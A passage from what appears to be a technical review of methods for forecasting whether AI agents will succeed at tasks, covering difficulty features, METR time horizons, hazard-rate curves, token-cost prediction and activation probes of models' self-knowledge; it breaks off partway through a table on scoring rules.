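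They computed 54 features. Thirteen described the reference patch, such as the number of lines it deleted. Fourteen described the repository, such as the number of files and how deeply the folders were nested. The other 27 described the language of the prompt, including its length, the number of pronouns per sentence and other signs of grammatical ambiguity.

The aim was to predict whether the agent would solve a task at least once in its recorded runs. The two best predictors, each built from many decision trees, reached an AUROC of 0.863 on unseen tasks. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted features much as the regression of Ge and colleagues does, reached only 0.750. This gap suggests that the features interact. For example, a scattered patch lowers the forecast by a different amount in a repository with many top-level folders than in one with few.

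The probabilities were also well calibrated. One of these predictors, XGBoost, had a Brier score of 0.129, compared with 0.219 for predicting the average success rate of 67.5% for every task.

To find out which features mattered, Al-Haque and Johnson calculated SHAP values, which divide the difference between a forecast and the average forecast among the features. The number of deleted lines mattered most, with an average effect of 0.406 on the log-odds of success, followed by the number of separate blocks of edits and the average distance between those blocks. Together these three accounted for 29% of the total effect of all 54 features. The number of top-level folders in the repository ranked fourth, at 0.153. Higher values of all four features lowered the forecast.

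The three leading features all describe the reference patch, so nobody could measure them for an unsolved bug. But a predictor that used only the repository features reached 0.839, close to the 0.846 for the patch features alone. Taken at face value, this means that repository features can forecast an agent's success almost as well as features of the solution.

A less encouraging explanation is that the predictor may have learned that tasks from certain repositories usually fail. Al-Haque and Johnson divided the tasks at random, with about 29 tasks per repository, so most repositories had tasks in both the training set and the test set. The exact number of files and bytes nearly identifies a repository. Such a predictor would help with the next bug in a familiar repository, but not with one in a new repository.

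Other evidence that repository information helps predict difficulty is weak. Ge and colleagues found that adding the repository to the issue text raised the AUROC by at most 0.017. Lee and colleagues predicted the difficulty of 2,594 tasks from 151 features and found that the contribution of their repository features had almost no correlation (0.03) with observed difficulty. But most of their tasks came from 12 repositories, so there was less variation to learn from.

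The prompt features were the least predictive, with an AUROC of 0.599 on their own. At least one of them was among the five largest influences for 70% of tasks with forecasts close to the average, compared with 7% of the hardest tasks. This does not show that wording has a larger effect on tasks near the average. The patch and repository features push the forecasts for hard tasks strongly towards failure, but near the average their effects are small or cancel out, so even a small effect of wording can reach the top five.

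Lee and colleagues also found little use in surface features of the issue, such as its length, its readability and whether it contained an error message. The contribution of these features had a correlation of only 0.05 with observed difficulty, compared with 0.41 for features of the code change, such as its size and how many functions it touched, and 0.34 for features of the tests.

The issue text contains useful information about difficulty. Ge and colleagues gained 0.068 on Verified from it alone, using ratings by a model that could understand the text. A count of pronouns does not show that an issue describes a subtle timing error, or that its last sentence names the function to change.

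### Difficulty from a model's uncertainty

Most of this evidence comes from software repair. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, studied 17 benchmarks that also cover mathematics, web browsing, office work and cybersecurity. They fitted IRT difficulties for 5,230 tasks from the results of 497 agents, then tried to predict the order of difficulty within each benchmark. They took their features from descriptions of the task, its environment and the available actions, without a reference solution, so their results are closer to what a forecaster could achieve on a real task.

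Their most distinctive feature is token entropy. A token is a word or part of a word, and a language model works by assigning probabilities to the possible next tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first wrote out some reasoning about each task, up to a limit of 4,000 tokens. A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B-Base, then read this text, and at each position Krsteski and Meyer calculated the entropy of its predictions:

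H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The sum runs over the possible next tokens v. If the small model assigns two tokens a probability of 50% each, the entropy is 0.69, and if it assigns one 99% and the other 1%, the entropy is 0.06. High entropy means the model could not easily predict how the reasoning would continue, which may be a sign of an unusual or difficult problem.

| Features | Rank correlation with difficulty |
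|---|---|
| Length of the task description | 0.086 |
| Embedding of the reasoning | 0.107 |
| Entropy from one small model | 0.193 |
| All features | 0.399 |

The full set included entropy from five small models, measures of how much those models disagreed, and information about the benchmark and the structure of the text. How entropy changed during the reasoning was more informative than its average, perhaps because a single surprising condition can make a problem hard without changing the average much.

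A rank correlation of 0.4 is modest. In a slightly different test, where the correlation was 0.45, the predictor put two tasks from the same benchmark in the right order 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is enough to sort a long list of candidate tasks roughly by difficulty, but the predictor would often be wrong about a particular pair.

### How much of a high AUROC comes from the tasks

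Krsteski and Meyer also object to the way Ge and colleagues measured success. When a predictor forecasts results for many agents at once, part of its AUROC comes from knowing which agents are strong. If a' and t' stand for the agent and the task in a failed run, the AUROC is the chance that

θ_a − β_t > θ_a' − β_t'

where a and t are the agent and the task in a successful run. If the predictor gives every task the same difficulty, the β terms cancel. The AUROC is then just the chance that the successful agent has the higher ability.

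A forecaster that ignores the task and uses only each agent's overall success rate can have a surprisingly high AUROC. Suppose a strong agent solves 80 of 100 tasks and a weak agent solves 20, and the forecasts are always 80% for the strong agent and 20% for the weak one. The 100 successes and 100 failures form 10,000 success-failure pairs. In 6,400 of them, the strong agent succeeded and the weak agent failed, so the success has the higher forecast. In 400, the weak agent succeeded and the strong agent failed, so the failure has the higher forecast. The remaining 3,200 are ties, which count as half, so the AUROC is 0.80.

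Krsteski and Meyer found that, on their own data, assigning every task the same difficulty gave an AUROC of 0.715. Assigning each task the average difficulty of its benchmark raised this to 0.806, even though this does not distinguish between tasks in the same benchmark. The fitted IRT difficulties reached 0.937.

The objection is right about the headline numbers. The AUROC of 0.841 on Verified should be compared with 0.718, the score of a baseline forecast that ignores the task, rather than with 0.5. Ge and colleagues used that baseline, so the objection does not remove their improvement of 0.123. Differences between benchmarks can't explain the improvement either, because they trained and tested on one benchmark at a time.

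Al-Haque and Johnson avoid this problem by studying a single agent. A constant forecast then has an AUROC of 0.5, so the whole rise to 0.863 comes from differences between tasks. The remaining doubt about their result is the overlap in repositories. Lee and colleagues avoid the problem of differing agent abilities by measuring rank correlation with each task's failure rate. When they held out three non-overlapping parts of SWE-bench in turn, the correlations were between 0.54 and 0.62. These are higher than Krsteski and Meyer's 0.399, but Lee and colleagues used the reference patches and tests.

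Evidence from outside software also holds despite the objection. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate 16,108 test questions on 18 scales, most of them from 0 to 5. The scales covered demands such as how much logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science a question required. A further rating measured how hard the answer was to guess. They trained a separate predictor for each of 15 language models to forecast that model's success from these ratings.

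Each predictor covered only one model, so a constant forecast would again have had an AUROC of 0.5. The predictors based on ratings had an average AUROC of 0.839, weighted toward the more accurate models, and an expected calibration error of 0.011. A language model trained directly on the text of the questions had almost the same AUROC, 0.840, but a calibration error of 0.043. It took 300 hours of processing for each model whose success it predicted, whereas the predictor based on ratings took four seconds.

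The study used single questions rather than multi-step tasks, and its strongest model was OpenAI's o1, which is now old. Still, it shows that a few readable ratings can produce probabilities that closely match success rates. Ge and colleagues reported only AUROC for agents, so we don't know whether an agent succeeds on 70% of the tasks to which their method gives a 70% chance.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues point out that a difficulty score gives every run of the same task by the same agent the same forecast, so it cannot show which run will fail. Changing the features used to compute the score does not remove this limit.

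### Compared with a solver's probing run

Two of the methods for agents resemble the probing runs used for SAT solvers, because a language model does some work on each task before the forecast.

The closest is the repository exploration in the study by Ge and colleagues. GPT-5.4 had a command line and a Python interpreter, and was told to inspect the code with 8 to 15 tool calls and then rate it, without trying to solve the task.

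This exploration was much less useful than a solver's probes. Adding the repository ratings to the issue text raised the AUROC by 0.003 to 0.017, whereas the most important feature for the hardest random formulas came from a probe. One likely reason is that a probe measures progress in an actual attempt, while GPT-5.4 rated the code without attempting the task.

The written reasoning that Krsteski and Meyer used is more like the beginning of an attempt, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it without touching the environment, and the agent being forecast may run on a different model. Krsteski and Meyer estimate that their features need 25 times fewer tokens than measuring difficulty directly with ten runs per task. Their figures work out to about 40,000 tokens per task for the features and 100,000 for one run. The features compare better on price, because small models read many of those tokens. They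 save many tokens for a benchmark designer who would otherwise need ten or more runs, but someone deciding whether to attempt one task once could use 40% as many tokens on the forecast as on the attempt.

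## Forecasting from the length of a task: human time, number of steps and token cost

Long tasks are usually harder than short ones, and a forecaster can often guess a task's length without studying the code. Length can mean the time a skilled person would need, the number of steps the agent has to take, or the number of tokens it will use. Most of the evidence concerns human time.

### Time horizons

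METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take a person between one second and 30 hours. They include picking out the shell script from four file names, which takes a person three seconds, and making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, which takes eight hours.

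Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempted most of the tasks against the clock. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which limits the influence of one very slow person. Each agent then attempted each task about eight times, and Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to its results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's human time, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is close to the one used in item response theory, except that it uses the log of human time instead of a difficulty score learned from other agents' results.

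When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. The 80% horizon, where the odds of success are four to one, is h divided by 4^(1/β). If an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and β is 0.8, its 80% horizon is 21 minutes. Its chance of success is 75% on a half-hour task and 25% on an eight-hour task.

The log of human time explained about 80% of the variation in success rate between tasks. This figure makes human time look like a better predictor than it is, because the success rates were averaged over all the models, which removes much of the luck and the differences between agents. The tasks also differed in length by a factor of about 100,000, so even a rough measure could separate the shortest from the longest.

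Tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. If its chance had been 50% on each of these tasks, it would have passed all six runs on only one task in 64. A forecast of 50% for each task would have been well calibrated but would not have distinguished between them.

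A task's length does not capture what Kwa and colleagues call messiness. They scored the longer tasks on 16 factors, such as whether the environment changes while the agent works and whether resources are limited. Among tasks of equal length, agents did worse on the messier ones. Transcripts of failed runs suggested that agents had particular trouble when they got no clear feedback or had to look for information the task did not supply.

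### The newest horizons

When Kwa and colleagues first published their results in March 2025, the best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of about an hour. A later version of their paper put o3 at about 110 minutes. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because few of the tasks were long enough to be hard for the model. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

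Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on November 20, 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) summarises an account in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, so a forecast based on last year's horizon would be far too low for a current model.

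A horizon measured on tidy tasks may be far too high for other work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google had released for their internal work. At 80% success, the METR-style estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam derived those estimates from the models' scores on a general capability index, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. But the direction of the gap is consistent with the finding on messiness, and even a much smaller gap would make a forecast for a company's own research tasks badly wrong.

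### A constant chance of failure

The logistic curve describes how success falls with length without explaining why. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve with an explanation attached. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of the task, counted in human time. Its success rate then halves with every further half-life:

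P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds at 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success.

In this model, the hazard (the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far) is constant. This predicts ratios between horizons that are easy to check. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon should be about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

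For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Ord took 50% and 80% horizons of 59 and 15 minutes from METR's early results, a ratio of 0.25. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) quotes METR's figures from March 2026, which are about 55 and 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.36. A constant hazard predicts a ratio of about 0.32, which lies between these two estimates for the same model, so this comparison can't show whether the hazard is constant. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons across their models, whereas a constant hazard implies about three times.

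### Small errors over many steps

One way to get a constant hazard is to build a task out of many equal steps that must all succeed. If each of n steps succeeds with probability r, independently of the others, then

P(success) = rⁿ

An agent that is 99% reliable at each step has a 49% chance of completing 70 steps. At 98% per step the chance is 24%, and at 99.5% it is 70%.

This makes it hard to forecast success on a long task from the reliability of single steps. In 100 observed steps, an agent with 99% reliability makes one error on average, and an agent with 98% reliability makes two. It would take several hundred steps to tell these agents apart with any confidence, yet the 99% agent is twice as likely to finish the task. A record of whole tasks of similar length is a better basis for a forecast, because it doesn't require multiplying the reliabilities of single steps.

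The calculation also assumes that any error ruins the task and that one error does not affect the chance of another. Both assumptions are doubtful for agents, which can notice a failed test and try something else. Suppose an agent makes an error on 2% of its steps but repairs half of them in time. It is then effectively 99% reliable per step, so its chance of completing 70 steps is 49%, rather than the 24% a forecaster would get by counting every error.

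Agents have become better at recovering from failed actions. Kwa and colleagues attributed 12 of 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 model to repeating actions that had already failed, compared with 2 of 32 by the later model o1. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early. The two sets of runs are not strictly comparable because o1 was failing at harder tasks, but the drop in repeated actions is large.

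Errors can also cause more errors. *The Ineliminable Anchor* describes experiments in which earlier mistakes raised the error rate at later steps for models that answered without reasoning first. With reasoning switched on, the accuracy of Qwen3, an open-weight model, stayed relatively stable up to turn 100. The experiments gave the models the knowledge and the plan they needed, so the mistakes were in carrying out the plan. A model that tries to correct itself may also replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

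The simple formula gives too low a chance of success when an agent can recover from its errors, and too high a chance when one error causes others. These effects could offset each other, so a constant hazard could fit reasonably well even for an agent whose steps are far from independent.

### Does the hazard fall during a task?

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard. A new analysis of METR's data had fitted a Weibull curve, which has one more parameter:

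P(success) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The fitted values were below 1 for every model and mostly around 0.6. For people, the value was about 0.37.

The logistic and Weibull curves give similar forecasts for tasks near the 50% horizon but very different ones for tasks far from it. The table gives forecasts for an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours, using β = 0.8 for the logistic curve and k = 0.6 for the Weibull curve.

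| Human time | Constant hazard | Logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99.4% | 97.9% | 96.2% |
| 30 minutes | 84% | 75% | 74% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 6% | 25% | 20% |
| 40 hours | 0.0001% | 8% | 2% |

A one-minute task is six times as likely to fail on the Weibull curve as with a constant hazard. The logistic and Weibull curves fit METR's data about equally well, but Ord notes that the 99% horizon is 20 times shorter on the Weibull fit. So nobody can yet say with confidence how short a task must be for an agent to complete it 99% of the time.

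Ord pointed out in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce a curve with a falling hazard, so a good fit to such a curve does not show that agents become more reliable as they work. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard on every task, with a half-life of 30 minutes on half of the tasks and eight hours on the other half. It succeeds at 45% of two-hour tasks. If all the tasks had the same half-life, that would imply a success rate of about 4% at eight hours. With the mixture, the rate is 25%, because the agent still solves half of the easier tasks. The hazard seems to fall only because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier kind.

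Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves in general that a curve fitted to tasks of different lengths can never rule out a hazard that rises within each task, however much data it uses. Repeated runs of the same task can help. If the hazard is constant, two successful runs of a one-hour task are as likely as one successful run of a two-hour task, because both require two hours without failure. If the hazard falls during a task, the single two-hour success is more likely than the two one-hour successes, because its second hour is safer than its first.

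Zhao applied a version of this comparison to METR's records and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. In METR's older results, the evidence suggested a rising hazard for the five strongest models. In the newer results, it suggested a rising hazard for most of the strongest models when Zhao used all the tasks, but for none of them when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on.

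The comparison assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task continued for another hour, and that long tasks have the same mix of easy and hard cases as short ones. If difficulty for agents grows faster than human time, the data would look the same as if errors were compounding. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to run agents on shorter and longer versions of the same task.

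This dispute often doesn't matter for forecasting success on a new task. If the task resembles those used to fit the curve, the average success rate at its length is a reasonable forecast, whether failures come from compounding errors or from a mix of easier and harder tasks. The cause matters more when extrapolating beyond the data, for example to a task longer than any METR has tested.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

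Human time also correlates with difficulty for agents when researchers estimate difficulty separately. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimated the difficulty of METR's tasks by fitting an item response model to agents' results. A linear fit between these estimates and the log of human time explained 81% of the variation.

The wide range of task lengths raises the R², as it did in the original fit. If the tasks were spread evenly on a log scale from one second to 30 hours, an R² of 0.81 would mean that human times predicted from difficulty were typically off by a factor of about four. If the scatter stayed the same but the tasks differed in length by at most a factor of ten, human time would explain only about 15% of the variation in difficulty. Length is therefore much more useful for distinguishing a five-minute task from a five-hour one than for ranking the tasks within a typical benchmark.

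The relationship between difficulty and log human time may not be linear everywhere. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, allowed for a curve when they analysed 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty hardly changed between two and 30 minutes of human time, and rose almost linearly with log time elsewhere. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Whether a task would take a person five minutes or 25 makes little difference to a forecast.

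*BRIDGE* also uses its line in the other direction, to estimate human times for benchmarks that lack exact ones, including SWE-bench Verified. This saves paying people to attempt the tasks, but it requires results from agents that have already attempted them, so it can't estimate the length of a task that no agent has tried.

### Estimating the length of a new task

Nobody knows how long a new task will take a person until someone has done it, and by then there is usually no reason to give it to an agent. A forecaster therefore has to estimate the length, and any error in the estimate carries over into the forecast. Suppose the agent with a two-hour horizon is given a task that would take a person two hours. On the logistic curve, its chance of success is 50%. If the forecaster guesses 30 minutes, the forecast is 75%, and if the guess is eight hours, it is 25%.

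Errors of this size are plausible because people differ so much in how long they take. When Kwa and colleagues studied real changes to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times and were worse than the maintainers' times would have predicted. An engineer who thinks "this would take me 20 minutes" may be describing a task that counts as several hours on METR's scale, so a forecast based on that estimate is likely to be too optimistic.

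Even METR's measured human times are uncertain. Only 286 of 558 human attempts at the longer tasks succeeded, and the measured times exclude the failures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Cotra notes that human times for the longest tasks are more often guesses than measurements.

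This matters less if the same kind of person estimates every task. If someone always guesses a third of the true time and fits the curve to those guesses and past results, the fitted horizon will also be a third of its true length, so the forecasts won't change. Inconsistent estimates make forecasts worse because no single correction can fix them.

Krsteski and Meyer found that the length of a written request is almost unrelated to its difficulty, which makes it a poor substitute for the length of the task. For example, a one-line request to make a program faster can take days to complete.

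### Forecasting token cost

The number of tokens an agent uses is the closest counterpart to a solver's running time, and it largely determines what a run costs. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) tested whether agents with access to their tools and the coding environment could predict how many input and output tokens they would use on a coding task before starting it. The forecasts captured broad trends, but their correlation with actual use was weak to moderate.

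Most of the cost came from input tokens, the text a model reads, even after the discount that providers give for text it has recently read. This helps explain why cost is hard to predict. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record of a run, and the model rereads the whole record at every step. A 20-step run then uses 210,000 input tokens and a 40-step run uses 820,000, so an agent that expects 20 steps but takes 40 will use almost four times the input it predicted. Token use was also heavy-tailed, like the running times of many SAT solvers.

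The token cost of a task depends partly on how the task is worded. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) compared different specifications of coding tasks and found that careful wording could substantially reduce token use on some of them. It also used a probe that needs little compute to predict the cost of a new task, which suggests that cost forecasts don't have to rely on the agent's own estimate.

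Forecasting an agent's token cost is less useful for predicting success than forecasting a SAT solver's running time. A systematic SAT solver that runs for long enough will finish with a correct answer, whereas an agent can finish quickly, using few tokens, with a patch that fails. When a run has a token limit, the chance of finishing within it is only an upper bound on the chance of success. If an agent has a 70% chance of finishing within the limit, and 60% of the patches it finishes in time are correct, its chance of success is 42%.

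## The case for self-knowledge: reading and training a model's sense of its own limits

Two tasks can look equally hard from the outside even if the software library used in one appeared thousands of times in a model's training data and the library used in the other never did. The model's internal calculations might reflect this difference, which the text and length of the tasks don't show. If so, the model has information about its chances before attempting a task that no outside predictor has.

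### Training a model to predict what it knows

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested this with single questions rather than agent tasks. They wanted to measure P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. To do so, they had a model answer each trivia question 30 times, with some randomness in each answer. If 20 of the answers were right, the true P(IK) for that question was 67%.

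They then gave the model an extra output, called a value head, that produces a probability instead of a word. For the question with 20 right answers, the training data contained 20 copies labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". Training adjusted the whole model along with the new head. The head gives its forecast after the model has read the last word of the question and before it starts to answer.

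The name P(IK) is slightly misleading because the value can be high even when the model lacks the relevant knowledge. A model that picks a random number between 1 and 100 will name a non-prime about three-quarters of the time, so its P(IK) for "name a non-prime" is about 0.75 even if it knows nothing about primes. This is a problem for studying knowledge, but not for forecasting, which only requires the chance of success.

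The table shows AUROCs for the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters.

| Questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Completing a story | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| School maths word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The second column adds training on arithmetic, Python and stories, but neither column includes the maths word problems. A model trained only on trivia could rank questions of every other kind better than chance, though often only slightly.

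The probabilities transferred less well than the ranking. On the stories, the trivia-trained model gave low forecasts to almost everything, and its Brier score of 0.431 was far worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always forecasting 50%. On the maths problems, the model was mostly underconfident after training on trivia and overconfident after training on all four kinds.

The forecasts also responded to information in the prompt. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model forecast an 18% chance of answering correctly. When Kadavath and colleagues placed a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, the forecast rose to 78%, although training had never included such articles. Hints for maths problems also raised the forecast. Even hints that led to a wrong answer raised it, though by less than good ones did.

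These results don't prove self-knowledge, because the model might have learned which questions are hard in general. To check, the researchers compared two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text, using only trivia questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. Model A's average forecast was 46% on the questions only A got right and 41% on those only B got right. Model B's average was 48% on the questions only B got right and 41% on the others. The forecasts therefore contained some information specific to each model, but only enough to shift them by about six percentage points.

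### Reading a forecast from activations

Training for P(IK) changes the model, so it can't show how much the model already "knew" about its chances. A linear probe leaves the model as it is. As a model reads a question, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The activations at the last token of the question draw on everything the model has read. A probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results:

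P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Researchers run the model on many questions, save its activations before it answers, record whether each answer was correct, and fit w and b to these records. A probe this simple can do little computation of its own, so if it predicts well, the information must already have been easy to read from the activations.

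Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used an even simpler version. They averaged the activations for questions the model answered correctly, subtracted the average for those it got wrong, and used the result as the weights. Suppose there are only two activations, with averages of (3, 1) for correct answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones. The difference is (2, 0), so only the first activation matters. If a new question's first activation is 2.5, it is above the midpoint of 2, so the method predicts a correct answer.

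They trained probes on trivia questions for six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, then tested the probes on other subjects. One alternative predictor used only an embedding of the question's text, and another used the model's stated confidence. The AUROCs below are for the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B.

| Test questions | Text only | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.759 | 0.580 | 0.826 |
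| Birth years of notable people | 0.583 | 0.594 | 0.708 |
| Countries of cities | 0.672 | 0.694 | 0.880 |
| Olympic medals | 0.568 | 0.665 | 0.770 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.449 | 0.913 | 0.835 |
| School maths word problems | 0.573 | 0.598 | 0.499 |

For the other five models, the text-only predictor was better than the probe on the trivia questions. But on new subjects, cities and birth years, the probe beat both alternatives for all six models. This suggests that the text-only predictor had learned which trivia topics a model was weak on, while the probe measured something closer to a model's general confidence in a fact. Some models occasionally answered "I don't know", and the probe gave those questions especially low scores.

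On the maths word problems, no method scored above 0.601 for any model. Probes trained on these problems could predict success on them, so the activations contained relevant information, but the weights that worked for facts did not work for reasoning. This is a serious weakness for forecasting agents' success, because their tasks are usually more like reasoning than like recalling which country a city is in.

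Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes directly on maths and coding problems. They compared the probes with two other predictors, one using the frequencies of words in the question and the other using only the question's length. The results below are average AUROCs over three sets of maths problems. The Qwen models answered each problem once, while GPT-OSS-20B's answer was the most common of five attempts.

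| Model | Success rate | Probe | Word frequencies | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 72% | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 81% | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 87% | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 91% | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 92% | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

The probe scored higher in all of these cases, but not for single answers by Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small general-purpose model, where question length scored 0.73 and the probe 0.68. On coding problems, the best probe scored 0.91, but word frequencies alone scored 0.86 for one of the models. Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test whether a probe trained on maths works on code.

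The last three rows show a worse problem. When GPT-OSS reasoned more before answering, it solved more problems, but a probe was less able to predict beforehand which ones. This is probably because success then depends on thousands of tokens of reasoning that the model has not yet written. Agents write far more than that between reading a task and finishing it. A small neural network using the same activations reached an AUROC of 0.76 at high reasoning, so some of the information was still there in a more complicated form. But the same kind of network did worse than the linear probe at predicting the model's success rate on each problem in another maths set.

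### Difficulty for people and difficulty for the model

Lugoloobi and colleagues also used about 4,000 problems from a maths competition for secondary school students, each with a difficulty score calculated from the students' results. They trained one set of probes to predict these scores and another to predict the model's own success rate.

Probes of a model's activations predicted how hard a problem is for human students much more accurately than they predicted the model's own success. The rank correlations were 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty and 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's success.

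How hard a problem is for the model differs from how hard it is for students. At every level of reasoning, the probe's forecasts of GPT-OSS's success were more accurate than forecasts based on the students' scores. As reasoning increased, the correlation between the predicted difficulty for the model and the difficulty for students fell from about 0.65 to 0.45. GPT-OSS also wrote more on problems that students found hard, even when it could reliably solve them, so a long chain of reasoning is a poor sign that the model is about to fail.

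This is some of the best evidence for self-knowledge, because forecasts based on how hard tasks are for people would have been less accurate. It also suggests that a model's stated forecasts might go wrong by drawing on its clear representation of which tasks are hard for people instead of its weaker representation of which are hard for the model.

### Probes on agents at work

In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) applied probes to agents repairing real software. They recorded 22,714 runs by two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, on SWE-bench Verified and the public part of SWE-bench Pro. The median run had 52 steps. After every edit, they checked whether the code passed the benchmark's tests, then trained probes to predict the result from the model's activations.

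The best probe for whether the current code was correct reached an AUROC of 0.83 for Qwen and 0.73 for Laguna. Probes trained on one benchmark still worked on the other, though their AUROC usually fell by 0.04 to 0.09. These probes read the model during a run, so they don't forecast success before it starts. But Silva and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether the code would be correct a certain number of steps later.

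| Steps ahead (Laguna) | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

They estimate that such predictions work up to roughly 25 steps ahead, a distance they call the latent programming horizon. Half of the runs lasted more than 52 steps, so a probe at the start of a typical run would have to predict an outcome well beyond this horizon.

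The probe scores may also overstate how much the model anticipates. The code nearly always fails the tests before the first edit, so a probe could score above 0.5 by telling early steps from late ones, without any information about the quality of the code. It could also do so by recognising hard tasks. Silva and colleagues' probes scored 0.50 when retrained on shuffled labels, but this control does not rule out either explanation. Comparing runs of the same task, as Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues did with their own probes, removes the effect of task difficulty.

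On simpler tasks, probes can predict the outcome much earlier. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports that probes on the activations of small agents in TextCraft, a text-based crafting game, predicted eventual failure after a single round with AUROCs of 0.86 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.81 for Qwen3-1.7B. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the probe for Qwen3-1.7B scored only 0.59 after the first round but 0.90 after the third. The agent apparently had to see some of the shop before its activations carried much information about the outcome.

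### From activations to stated forecasts

A successful probe shows that the information exists, but the model may not use it. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026), probes judged the validity of proposed answers to planning problems with 66% accuracy, while the models' stated judgements were right only 50% of the time. In 32% of cases, the probe was right and the model's statement was wrong.

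Models act on some of their self-knowledge. In an experiment from *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, a model could answer each hard question itself or pass it to a teammate. Most of the models tended to keep questions they had answered correctly in an earlier test. The correlation between keeping a question and having answered it correctly was at most 0.32, on a scale where 1 means perfect self-knowledge. Even this may overstate the models' self-knowledge, since a model could have used surface cues such as the length of a question.

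If a model's activations hold more information about its limits than its output does, training might close that gap. Ordinary training for reasoning widens it. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and nothing in the reward encourages the model to express doubt.

### Why a proper scoring rule rewards honesty

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the true probability, as they do under the Brier score. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not proper. The table shows the expected penalty under both rules when the true chance of success is 70%.

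| Stated chance | Squared error (Brier) | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
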